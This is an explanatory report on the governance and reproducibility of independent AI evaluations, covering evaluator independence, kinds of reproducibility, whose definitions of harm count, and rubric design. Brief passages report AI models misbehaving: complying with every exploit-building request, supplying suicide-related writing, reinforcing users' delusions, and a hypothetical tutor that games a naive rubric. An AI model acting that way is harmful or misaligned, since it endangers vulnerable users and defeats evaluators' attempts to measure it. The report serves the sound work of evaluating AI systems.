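# Reproducibility and Governance of Independent Third-Party AI Evaluations

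## What independent AI evaluators do and what reproducibility means

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Companies that build AI systems run many of these tests on their own products. An independent evaluator, often called a third-party evaluator, is an organization that tests a system it neither built nor sells and reaches its own conclusions. Regulators, buyers and the developers themselves act on those conclusions, mostly without repeating the work. Reproducibility concerns whether anyone could repeat it, and the term covers several checks that establish quite different things.

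### Who tests from outside

Governments run some of the best-known evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the country's science and technology ministry. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI had three OpenAI models try to break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Nine countries and the European Union also pool their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guide for third-party evaluators is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

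Among nonprofits, METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include three METR staff members, counts that review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of its four levels of assurance. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives a university example, Stanford's HELM project, which puts many language models through the same tests and scores them on several measures. The commercial firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy tasks in one hacking suite, compared with 14% for its predecessor, and that neither solved any at the hardest level. The consultancy Accenture entered the field in autumn 2026 through a partnership with Anthropic (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional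 Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

How independent a test is depends on more than the type of organization that ran it. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) grades independence by how much the developer controls which systems outsiders may examine, what questions they may ask and what becomes public. Funding also matters. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cite in 75 system cards, which they publish alongside new models. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves and helped fund some of the outside evaluators that ran the rest.

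### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

Developers have advantages in testing their own systems. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), acknowledges that they have ready access to the relevant material and that their methods were more mature than outsiders' at the time. It adds that a company may examine itself more rigorously when nobody will publish the findings. But a company may also judge itself more leniently. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the outside evaluator Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Chowdhury has a stake in outside evaluation, so a measured argument for it would carry more weight than her remark.

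In 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported benchmark results (scores on standard sets of test tasks) on which its model V4 roughly matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) committed in advance to a full suite of nine benchmarks and found V4 about eight months behind the frontier. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a set of software tasks that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The choice of tests is enough to produce the gap between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's, even if DeepSeek falsified nothing.

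CAISI is not neutral here. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page that gives the centre's new name, lists assessing "adversary" systems and defending American interests abroad among the centre's duties. Committing to the suite beforehand is a good answer to the suspicion that CAISI picked tests to suit its interests, but an incomplete one because outsiders cannot run PortBench.

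Publishing no results can mislead as much as publishing selected ones. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published no results on hacking ability, security or safeguards for its model GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build working software exploits.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that tutors children aged eleven to fourteen in mathematics and science, and a school authority asks an independent evaluator whether pupils should use it. (The case and all its numbers are invented.)

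The evaluation begins with a **risk**, in this case the teachers' fear that the chatbot will do the homework and the pupils will learn nothing. Parents may have other fears, such as that the chatbot will explain things wrongly or mishandle a child who mentions being bullied, but those need separate tests.

A fear is too vague to measure, so the evaluator turns it into a **construct**, the quality that the test is meant to measure. Here the construct is support for the pupil's own reasoning, meaning that the chatbot finds the step where the pupil is stuck, helps with that step and leaves the rest to the pupil. The definition also has to state what it excludes, which in this case is factual accuracy and the handling of distress.

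The **items** come next. They are 200 conversations, each consisting of a homework problem and five pupil messages, which the evaluator writes with teachers. Software sends the messages one at a time, and the chatbot replies to each. Because the pupil's side is fixed, every run starts from the same material, but the pupil never reacts to what the chatbot has just said.

The **rubric** sets out how to judge a finished conversation. The International Network describes a rubric as a set of scoring levels, drawn up with experts in the subject, each with explicit criteria. The tutor's has three:

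- Level 0: the chatbot gives the solution before the pupil has tried a step.
- Level 1: it holds back the solution, but its help does not address the pupil's actual mistake.
- Level 2: it addresses the mistake and leaves the next step to the pupil.

The **protocol** is the full procedure: the items, the chatbot's version and settings, the exact instructions it receives, the number of runs, the scoring and the analysis. Small details can change the scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for that purpose, scores were 5–10% lower. If the evaluator wants to adjust the protocol, it should use practice conversations and leave the 200 untouched, or it will fit the test to the system.

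A **grader** then applies the rubric. Teachers could grade all 200 transcripts, but more often an AI model does. The evaluator then compares the model's grades with teachers' grades on a sample.

Suppose 150 of the 200 conversations reach level 2, giving a **score** of 75%. The standard error of a proportion *p* over *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here √(0.75 × 0.25/200), or about 3.1 percentage points. That gives a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 81%. The formula assumes that the 200 were drawn at random from all the conversations pupils might have. A few teachers scripted them instead, so the interval is probably too narrow.

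The **report** comes last. Besides the score, it should state who built the test and who ran it, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends. It should also define the evaluation boundary, which is the version, users, uses and conditions to which the finding applies. AISI did this when it wrote that its hacking results came from models with their cyber safeguards switched off and did not describe the models as the public uses them. For the tutor, the boundary covers one version, two subjects and one age group. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that the evaluator review the finding and reassess the system when the company updates the underlying model.

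### Four things "reproducible" can mean

The least strict check is to recompute the score from the stored transcripts and grades and get 150 again. A match rules out arithmetic errors, bugs in the counting code and misprints. A stricter check has the grader mark the stored transcripts again, which also reveals inconsistent grading. Neither check runs the chatbot, so neither can show whether it would behave the same way tomorrow.

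That requires the evaluator to repeat the test. Chatbots choose their words partly by chance, and the International Network warns that answers vary even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove that chance, partly because of how providers batch requests. If three more runs of the tutor test give 148, 153 and 151, the first result was not due to chance. Repeating the test cannot reveal a mistake that the team makes every time, such as using software that cuts off each reply after a hundred words.

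In a reproduction, a second team follows the published protocol on the same items and gets the same result within the stated uncertainty, measured by the spread between runs. The interval of 69% to 81% instead reflects the chance involved in sampling these 200 conversations, so a second team that counted 140 would not have reproduced the result, even though 70% lies inside that interval. If the results agree, the score does not depend on the first team's machines or unwritten habits. To check its configuration, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on servers it controlled and reproduced the developer's own GPQA-Diamond result. A failed reproduction is harder to interpret, since the cause may be a missing prompt, a compressed copy of the model or an unannounced update by the company.

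Replication tests the same claim with new items or a new setup. For example, another group might write 200 new conversations and check whether the tutor still does well. If it does, the first result did not depend on easy items or on contamination, which is the presence of test items in a model's training data. A score can be reproduced even when a broader claim about the model fails to replicate. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek V4's GPQA-Diamond score, but the claim that the model was nearly on par with the American frontier failed on other tests.

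The field's terminology does not distinguish between these checks. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, methods, code and conditions, which excludes tests on new items. *Evaluation Cards* puts a "replication package" and a "reproducibility guide" under a single heading. It therefore helps to ask which check someone made in each case.

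All of them depend on what the evaluator was allowed to see, keep and publish, so reproducibility is inseparable from governance. If the tutor's maker forbids the evaluator to keep transcripts, nobody can recompute the 75%. If access ends on release day, nobody can repeat the test, and if the prompts stay secret, no second team can reproduce it. AEF-1, an evaluators' standard from December 2025, sets minimum conditions of this kind. Taking part in an evaluation is no substitute for these conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in 2025 in which Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, yet no document shows that Kenya ran the models. The paper counts the capacity to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

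### Reliability and validity

Everything up to this point concerns reliability, which is how stable a result is when someone repeats the measurement, whether with another run or another grader. Validity is how well the result supports the claim people make from it, and it can fail in several places.

Paskov and colleagues define internal validity as the extent to which results represent the truth in the test setting and are not caused by flaws in the method. For example, internal validity suffers if the evaluator's software lowers the tutor's score by cutting off its replies. External validity is the extent to which results carry over to conditions outside the test. The scripted pupils don't sulk, change the subject or paste in the whole worksheet as real pupils do, so the tutor's score may not carry over to real use. Paskov and colleagues give a more serious example, in which Meta tested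 whether its openly released model Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests but did not account for users who cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Paskov and colleagues treat it as part of external validity, while the International Network treats the two as related but separate. Separating them seems more useful, because a test can fail to measure the intended quality before any question arises about whether its results hold outside the test.

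A test of a tutoring chatbot can give perfectly reproducible results without measuring whether the chatbot helps pupils. Suppose the evaluator runs short of money and replaces the three-level rubric with a rule that a simple program can apply: a conversation passes if the chatbot never states the final answer. A chatbot that answers every message with "What do you think you should try next?" would pass all 200 conversations. Anyone who recounted the stored results, repeated the test or reproduced it in another laboratory would also get 100%, as would anyone who used 200 new conversations with the same rule. The test is perfectly reliable, and its internal validity is fine because the program correctly counts what it was written to count. But the chatbot gives no help to a child who is stuck on fractions, and a good tutor fails whenever it confirms an answer that the pupil has worked out alone.

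According to the International Network, such mistakes can arise when evaluators decide to automate grading and drift towards measuring what a machine can score easily instead of what they care about. More runs will not reveal this, but other evidence might. Teachers could judge a sample of transcripts without knowing the program's verdicts, or pupils could try a similar problem the next day without the chatbot. If pupils who used the chatbot that scored 100% do no better than those who had no tutor, the rule was consistently measuring whether the chatbot withheld answers, not whether it helped them learn.

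## Whose definitions of risk an evaluation uses

The evaluator of the tutoring chatbot based the test on the teachers' fear about homework. Had the evaluator started from the parents' fear about a bullied child, the test would have used different conversations and a different rubric, and the same chatbot might have failed. Which test the school authority needed depends on whom the evaluator asked and who made the final decision on what counts as harm, so rerunning either test would not settle the question.

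### Finding out what people count as harm

Interviews suit the start of an evaluation, when evaluators don't yet know what to ask. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, interviewed five Indian health organizations before testing chatbots on medical questions. They had planned to collect sample questions and ideal answers, but soon switched to open conversation. One organization then explained that its chatbot had failed because health workers preferred to ask a colleague or search the web. Interviews reveal reasons like this, but from few people. The organizations' representatives warned that they could not stand in for users.

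Surveys reach far more people but fix the possible answers in advance. Kalkar and colleagues cite a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed as a result. The poll shows that people want protection but doesn't show which risks they want protection from. Asking raters to pick the better of two chatbot answers has a similar weakness. Schwartz and Waters (2026) object in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that such forced choices cover only a narrow range of what a system might do.

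In a deliberative workshop, people hear each other's reasons before they decide. Hamna and colleagues point to STELA, a project that held deliberative focus groups with underrepresented American communities to work out rules for chatbots. A workshop can produce a rule that no participant had in mind beforehand. But it includes few people, confident speakers can sway the group, and a second group might reach different rules.

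Incident and complaint records show what has gone wrong, but they omit harms that have not happened yet and people who never noticed the harm or did not know where to complain. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the organizations that deploy AI systems often do not collect this information at all. Logs of real conversations can also be difficult to turn into test questions. The Indian team adapted 260 questions from a working chatbot's logs but left them all out of the test, partly because many relied on earlier messages.

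Expert panels can spot hazards that users cannot see. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that the typical rater cannot tell whether an answer about Iranian nuclear negotiations treats the competing positions fairly. Forum AI sells expert panels, but it concedes that the choice of experts may matter more than any other design decision. An example in the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* shows why. A woman writes, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her, that she does not want him jailed, and that she wants to be safe. The chatbot replies in English with the relevant statute and the official who takes complaints. A lawyer might well judge that answer correct. A reply modelled on the experience of a helpline counsellor in New Delhi uses her own mix of languages and gives her the number of a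 confidential line that is open all night.

In public red-teaming, outsiders try to make a system misbehave. The talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* estimates that about a billion people use these systems, and that they speak more languages than a company's own testers are likely to. The makeup of the red team also matters, and Appel reports that Microsoft's includes outside specialists on particular kinds of harm. Red-teaming finds failures that nobody thought to ask about, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. A short exercise also cannot detect harm that builds up over months, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

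### Samiksha and Weval

The Indian study, which ran from June to August 2025, was the pilot of Samiksha, a joint project of the Collective Intelligence Project, Microsoft Research India and Karya, an Indian organization that pays people for data work. The team drew eight health topics from the interviews, and fifteen paid native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam wrote 810 questions on them. One asked whether papaya leaves help against dengue, and another whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children. Three models answered every question. Twenty-three native speakers, twelve of whom had also written questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness, and chose between pairs. They liked the Chinese model Qwen3 best and Meta's Llama 3.1 least, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the team had judge the same pairs, ranked the Indian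 model Sarvam-M first.

Hamna and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The questions tended to cover low-urgency matters, and the team's examples shaped what people wrote. A sample question about snakebite, for instance, led to several about rat bites. The question writers were also unusual for their community. They were aged 19 to 36, all used chatbots regularly, and all but one had a university education.

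In interviews, the health organizations said they wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, because people rarely describe their situation fully in a first message. But the test allowed only one reply per question, and none of the four criteria on the rating form rewarded asking. A chatbot that asked for details first, as the organizations wanted, could have lost marks for completeness.

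Samiksha has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in eleven languages and six subject areas, with over 100,000 human ratings, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. In the larger version, experts and civil society groups also review a sample of the ratings as a check. The organization reports that the two sides agreed, but its account doesn't include a rate of agreement.

Its other project, Weval, leaves more of the design to practitioners. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* presents it as a free platform on which experts such as doctors and teachers can run their own tests. The organization's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* explains that Weval combines these tests, which cover subjects such as mental health and regional legal reasoning, into composite leaderboards. A doctor can therefore decide what counts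 as a good answer about her patients, but whoever designs the leaderboard decides how much weight her test gets.

### When an average hides a minority

Even people who know a subject well disagree about what makes a good answer. One of the health organizations wanted reassuring, even slightly optimistic answers, and another wanted complete facts with references. Community health workers tended to prefer short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer ones. The Samiksha team merged these views into one rubric, which is convenient but can erase the views of the people with the most at stake.

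Suppose 100 people judge whether a chatbot's answer about living with a disability is harmful. Eight of the 80 people without a disability (10%) say it is, as do 18 of the 20 with one (90%). That makes 26 out of 100, so the answer passes a majority vote even though nearly all the panelists with a disability think it is harmful. A larger panel with the same mix would not help. If *w* is the share of panelists with a disability, the share who call the answer harmful is 0.1(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*, or 0.1 + 0.8*w*, which exceeds one half only when more than half of the panel has a disability.

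The simplest remedy is to report the two rates separately. Readers then see 10% and 90% and can apply their own decision rule. But the evaluator has to know who is affected and recruit enough of them. With 18 objections from 20 people, a 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With 4 objections from 5 people, it runs from about 38% to 96%, which is too wide to show whether most affected people object.

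Weighting produces a single verdict, but people can still disagree about the weights. If each group counts equally, the combined rate is 50%, and the outcome depends on how the rules treat a tie. A veto is more decisive, since the answer fails if, say, two thirds of the affected group object. That protects a minority from being outvoted, but it doesn't work when affected groups want opposite things. The organization that wanted optimism and the one that wanted full facts could each veto the other's preferred answer. Deliberation might change the votes, since some of the unaffected panellists may not have seen the problem. For a majority to object, at least 25 of the 72 who saw no harm would have to change their minds.

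Evaluations should report results by group by default, because readers can use the separate rates to calculate a weighted score or apply a veto, but can't recover those rates from a single figure such as 26%. A veto makes most sense for severe or irreversible harm, where wrongly clearing an answer does far more harm than wrongly rejecting one. Neither weighting nor a veto settles questions of fact. Living with dengue gives someone authority to say which advice is frightening or impossible to follow, but not whether papaya leaves are an effective treatment.

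### Contributing tests and deciding what counts as harm

Adan and colleagues examined who has the last word when evaluation is a joint effort. Their framework has four parts:

- **Power** covers authority over the design (the targets, tasks, measures and findings) and over the infrastructure (computing, data, funding and access to models).
- **Access** means the terms on which evaluators get those resources, including how long they last and whether a provider can withdraw them.
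- **Adequacy** asks whether the evaluation is rigorous and whether it fits the place it is about.
- **Independence** is the ability to choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval.

They searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept twelve projects. Three researchers coded each project separately, then discussed and resolved their disagreements.

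| Project | Control of design | Control of infrastructure | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint test (Kenya's part) | External | External | None |
| Joint test of AI agents (Kenya's part) | Shared | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google test on herbal medicine | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | External | External | Not assessed |
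| Uhura, science and truthfulness questions | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench, 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench, 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
| Qhala's critique of a medical benchmark | African | None used | Of the critique only |
| Review of AI in African universities | African | None used | Of the analysis only |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | African | Shared | Partial |
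| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti, sentiment in tweets | African | African | High |

No team that controlled the design of its evaluation was rated above "partial" for independence unless it also controlled the infrastructure. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern follows partly from the definition of independence, since nobody can run a test without infrastructure. The ratings also depend on the coding rules, which treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource but free computing credits from a company as something the company can take back. Sunbird's "high" rating depends on that rule, since a foundation grant paid for its computing.

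Money does not explain everything in the table. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for the Barcelona study but took no part in its design or analysis. The cost of hardware did not keep them out, since the study ran on a single consumer graphics card.

To see whether the pattern was unique to Africa, Adan and colleagues also coded the roles of ten government institutes in three joint tests by the international network, which gave 29 records. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Canada, like Kenya, has no recorded model runs, so national income cannot fully explain the pattern.

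The paper's most useful distinction is between content authority and framework authority. A team with content authority contributes tasks, data or languages, while one with framework authority decides what counts as harm, which measures and automated graders to use, and how to analyse the results. In the second test, Kenya's staff annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they gained content authority by also building the ten fraud and phishing tasks. Singapore still supplied the annotation guides and led the analysis, so Kenya could add a phishing task but not decide what made a model's response to it harmful. Samiksha's health organizations were in a similar position when the researchers reduced the organizations' advice to four criteria.

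A framework made elsewhere can also lack categories that matter locally. Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher and co-author of the Samiksha study, argues in Outlook India's *AI Summit 2026* (2026) that Western models are built around race and miss caste, the main axis of inequality in India. A test for racial bias still omits caste after it is translated into Hindi. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant in a joint test should lead the work on at least one category of harm, including its measures and scoring.

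The study relies on public documents, which limits what it can establish. Company contracts are secret. "Not documented" means only that nobody reported a role, and official reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Seven of the 29 records are blank because the report on the first test named only its three leaders. The documents also cannot show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and could not, or agreed to specialize in something else, though the researchers plan interviews that could answer this. Two of the three joint tests also count among the twelve African projects, so the two datasets are not independent.

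### Catastrophic and everyday risk

The question of who sets the framework also arises between developers and everyone else. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation is taking shape around the companies that build the most advanced models, and around catastrophic risk. Their table of eight American laws and proposals supports a narrower claim, since only three of the eight are limited to catastrophic risks. Connecticut's pilot programme uses harm standards set by the state, and an Ohio bill would let evaluators choose the risks. But the two measures they list as mandatory for developers, an Illinois law and the proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act, cover only catastrophic risk.

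A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress shows how much a definition of risk can leave out. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government could act only on an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model, and only if the event could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If a faulty benefits system underpaid 500,000 people by $1,000 each, the bill would not apply, because the damage would be only $500 million and the cause is not one of the three listed.

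Developers themselves describe outside testing in a way that fits the criticism. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, presents third-party assessment as a complement to companies' internal risk assessments, used to confirm safety claims or build confidence in them. An outsider in that role mostly answers questions that the developer has already chosen.

There is still a good case for putting catastrophic risk first. A school can drop a bad tutor, and an employer can compensate people whom a hiring tool rejected unfairly. Their complaints then help improve the next test. Testing for the risk of an engineered epidemic can't wait for complaints and has to happen before release, and few people have the skills and access to do it. Existing regulators often cover ordinary harms, and Kalkar and colleagues accept that a sector's existing rules can sometimes be enough. Even an unlikely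 catastrophe matters because of its scale, since a one in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills ten million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. The danger is not wholly speculative either, as Kalkar and colleagues recount a year in which AI agents hacked into government data and leaked users' information. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes policymakers turning to evaluators because of risks that serious.

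The weak point in the expected-toll argument is the probability of one in 10,000, which nobody can measure. If the true figure is one in ten million, the expected toll falls to one death a year. The argument from irreversibility is stronger because it does not need a precise number. It justifies giving catastrophic-risk evaluations priority for scarce access to unreleased models, but not defining risk as catastrophe for evaluators in general. Judging a maths tutor and judging help with a pathogen mostly require different experts, so testing one need not delay testing the other. The two do compete for money and legal mandates, and a law that requires only catastrophic-risk audits gives catastrophic-risk testing an advantage in that competition.

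### A shared outlook among evaluators

Some critics trace the emphasis on catastrophe to the evaluators themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. In a passage that Kalkar and colleagues quote, it describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and AI company staff, says the two groups have similar views about AI risk, and warns of a "monoculture".

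*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the AEF-1 standard. It reports that a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator, and that the head of a third, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the twelve grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many donors give priority to existential risk. He is hardly neutral about that outlook, since he dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims".

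Overlapping careers show that evaluators know each other, but comparing the harms each one tests for would be better evidence of whether they overlook the same things. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found evaluations mostly measure what text models can do and neglect their effects on users and society. That fits the monoculture theory, but the same gap would appear if developers granted access for some tests and not others.

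If the theory is right, agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two evaluators each miss 30% of serious harms. Both will miss the same harm only 9% of the time if their blind spots are unrelated, but 30% of the time if their blind spots are identical, in which case the second evaluator finds nothing the first missed. Reproducing an evaluation has the same limit, because the second team uses the first team's definition of harm.

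Kalkar and colleagues want neutrality to be a professional requirement for evaluators, but they admit that ideological conflicts are much harder to identify than financial ones. Schwartz and Waters, two of the four coauthors, also organize a forum that runs sponsored trials of AI in everyday use, so a wider scope for evaluations would serve their interests.

### Who should choose the risks

One way to widen a narrow circle of experts is to include the public, though lay people cannot define some rare or technical hazards. Samiksha's raters found accuracy hard to judge even when the team asked only for their general impression. Hardly any patient or parent could say which step in making a pathogen is the difficult one, so specialists are needed to test whether a model helps with that step.

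But a definition of risk also determines which outcomes matter and how much of each is too much. A virologist has no special authority over whether the threshold should be 50 deaths or 500. Deciding what to measure doesn't require much schooling either. The World Bank's *Community-led data collection in rural India* (2021) describes a project in Tamil Nadu in which villagers, many of them illiterate women, designed their own process for collecting data. They were working on village life, which they knew first-hand, so the project offers little evidence about pathogens, but it suggests that ordinary users can help define everyday harms. For technical hazards, it makes sense for specialists to describe what could happen and how likely it is, and for a broader group to decide what is unacceptable.

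Kalkar and colleagues would have legislators set the criteria for deciding which risks deserve regulation, such as how severe and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the people affected are. Evaluators would apply those criteria instead of making that decision themselves. This would make the decision more accountable, since voters can remove legislators but not evaluators.

Letting legislatures choose which risks to evaluate makes the choice more legitimate, but not necessarily broader. In 2021 New York City required audits of AI hiring tools for some kinds of discrimination but not for disability discrimination. Advocates who asked why were told it would be too hard to measure, according to Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose remarks appear in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). The Center adds that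 the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Both criticisms come from one advocacy group, but the omission is plain in the law. Lawmakers also wrote the Illinois act and the FRONTIER AI Act, which have the focus on catastrophe that Kalkar and colleagues criticise.

Legislators could instead set a minimum list of risks and leave evaluators free to test for others. They could also require evaluators to publish any harms that stakeholders raised but they did not test, and to explain why they left each one out. Under such a rule, every audit of a hiring tool in New York would have had to list disability discrimination as untested, and job applicants could have judged whether "too hard to measure" was a good enough reason.

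## Writing and scoring a rubric

An evaluator has to turn a chosen risk into rules that a grader can apply to a transcript, and the meaning of the score depends on those rules. Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that someone built. Building such a test involves several value judgements, some of which look like technical settings.

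### From a fear to a criterion

The tutoring chatbot's evaluator turned the teachers' fear about homework into a construct, support for the pupil's own reasoning. This definition contains a value judgement because it puts reasoning ahead of a finished worksheet. A parent whose child is upset over homework late in the evening may want the worksheet finished, and measurement can't show that this preference is wrong.

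Next the evaluator lists signs that a grader can observe, because nobody can see learning itself in a transcript. Suppose a pupil has to work out 1/2 + 1/3 and writes, "I think you add the tops and add the bottoms." A grader can see whether the chatbot deals with that misunderstanding, whether it gives the answer, 5/6, and whether it leaves the pupil something to do. Treating these signs as evidence of learning assumes that children learn more from steps they take themselves. That assumption is a factual claim, not a value judgement, so the evaluator should write it down where teachers can dispute it.

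The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to measure the parts of a construct separately. A single score for a whole reply can let a good part offset a harmful one. For example, Axios' *Study* (2026) describes mental health tests in which newer models urge a distressed user to seek support and, in the same reply, supply the suicide-related writing the user asked for. The tutor could similarly write "Have a go yourself first!" and then give the answer, so encouragement gets its own criterion.

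The main criterion, scored on the three levels set out earlier, is "The chatbot helps with the pupil's mistake and leaves the next step to the pupil." For the fractions problem, a level 0 reply is "The answer is 5/6." A level 1 reply is "Have a think about what fractions mean," which holds back the solution but ignores the mistake. A level 2 reply is "Halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes. What size could you cut both into?"

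The order of the levels is also a value judgement, since it ranks a useless hint above a complete solution. A teacher who thinks a stuck child gains more from a complete solution than from a useless hint would swap levels 0 and 1.

### General criteria and criteria for each question

The tutor's criterion applies to every conversation. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, also used general criteria in its mental health evaluation of August 2026. It worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define 14 behaviours, including reinforcing a delusion and helping the user reach human support. AI graders then scored over 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models. General criteria make it easy to compare models. Transluce reported that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82%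 for three older models.

KORA, a public benchmark of child safety, is organized by risk. In its test of eleven consumer apps, an AI model plays a child and holds four conversations with each app on each of 26 risks, or 104 per app. An AI grader scores each conversation 0, 1 or 2. The team also checks 22 features of each app, such as its sign-up process and account settings, and combines all the results into a grade from A to E. With only four conversations per risk, one conversation can change the average for that risk by a quarter of the scale.

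Other specialists have divided up child safety differently. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents KIDBench, which covers ages 7 to 11 and has ten categories designed for child users and a rubric based on developmental psychology. The version of KORA that tests models instead of apps has eight categories and 25 risks. Neither division is obviously wrong. Common Sense Media's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* warns that a rubric "can look thorough and still be one team's judgment calls", and says its own work has this problem too.

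Evaluators can reduce the problem by inviting objections before they settle the criteria. The original rubric for VERA-MH, a test from the mental health company Spring Health, covered suicide risk and came from practising clinicians and academics. It had five dimensions, each with four possible ratings (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025, *VERA-MH Concept Paper*). When Spring Health added a rubric on harm from other people, it opened that rubric for public comment (Spring Health, 2026). Comments can expose a missing category, but Spring Health, which sells mental health care, still chooses which comments to accept.

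OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a developer's own test, relies much more on criteria for individual questions. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, some that add points and some that subtract them, as Farrow, Li and colleagues explain in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports 5,000 conversations and 262 physicians across 60 countries, a scale beyond most outside evaluators. OpenAI also released physicians' grades on 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across many conversations, so outsiders can study how well the rubric works. In September 2026 the company released MentalHealthBench, built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) criticizes most earlier evaluations in that field for concentrating on emergencies and using broad, predefined criteria.

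Evidence suggests that specific criteria work better, at least for catching factual errors. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 490 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct answer and one containing a plausible falsehood. Three AI graders scored both answers with a generic rubric, with criteria adapted to the question, and with criteria that named the expected facts. The researchers calculated the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher, counting each tie as half. A perfect rubric would get 1, and a useless one 0.5.

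With the generic rubric, the result varied widely between graders, and the gap narrowed as the criteria became more specific. Removing the fact-checking criteria from the most specific rubrics lowered the figure for the hardest pairs from 0.79 to 0.66 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%. Even the best combinations of rubric and grader missed some of the hard falsehoods.

The tutor's evaluator can keep one general criterion and attach a note to each problem. For the fractions problem, the evaluator notes that the pupil is adding the denominators and that the answer is 5/6, so a grader who is weak at mathematics doesn't have to find the mistake unaided.

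### Weights and the pass mark

Suppose 150 of the 200 conversations score at level 2, 30 at level 1 and 20 at level 0, while a rival chatbot gets 140, 58 and 2. If only level 2 earns credit, the first chatbot leads by 75% to 70%. If level 1 earns half credit, the rival leads by 84.5% to 82.5%. If level 1 earns credit *w*, the two tie when 150 + 30*w* = 140 + 58*w*, so the rival leads when *w* is above about 0.36. The transcripts can't determine what *w* should be, because it expresses how bad a useless hint is compared with a solution handed over too early.

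In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models on 809 measures and found that the rankings changed with the weights. Even in an equally weighted average of harm avoidance and helpful behaviour, the harm scores would affect the order more, because the ten models were 38.6 points apart on avoiding harmful behaviour and only 15.9 points apart on helpful behaviour.

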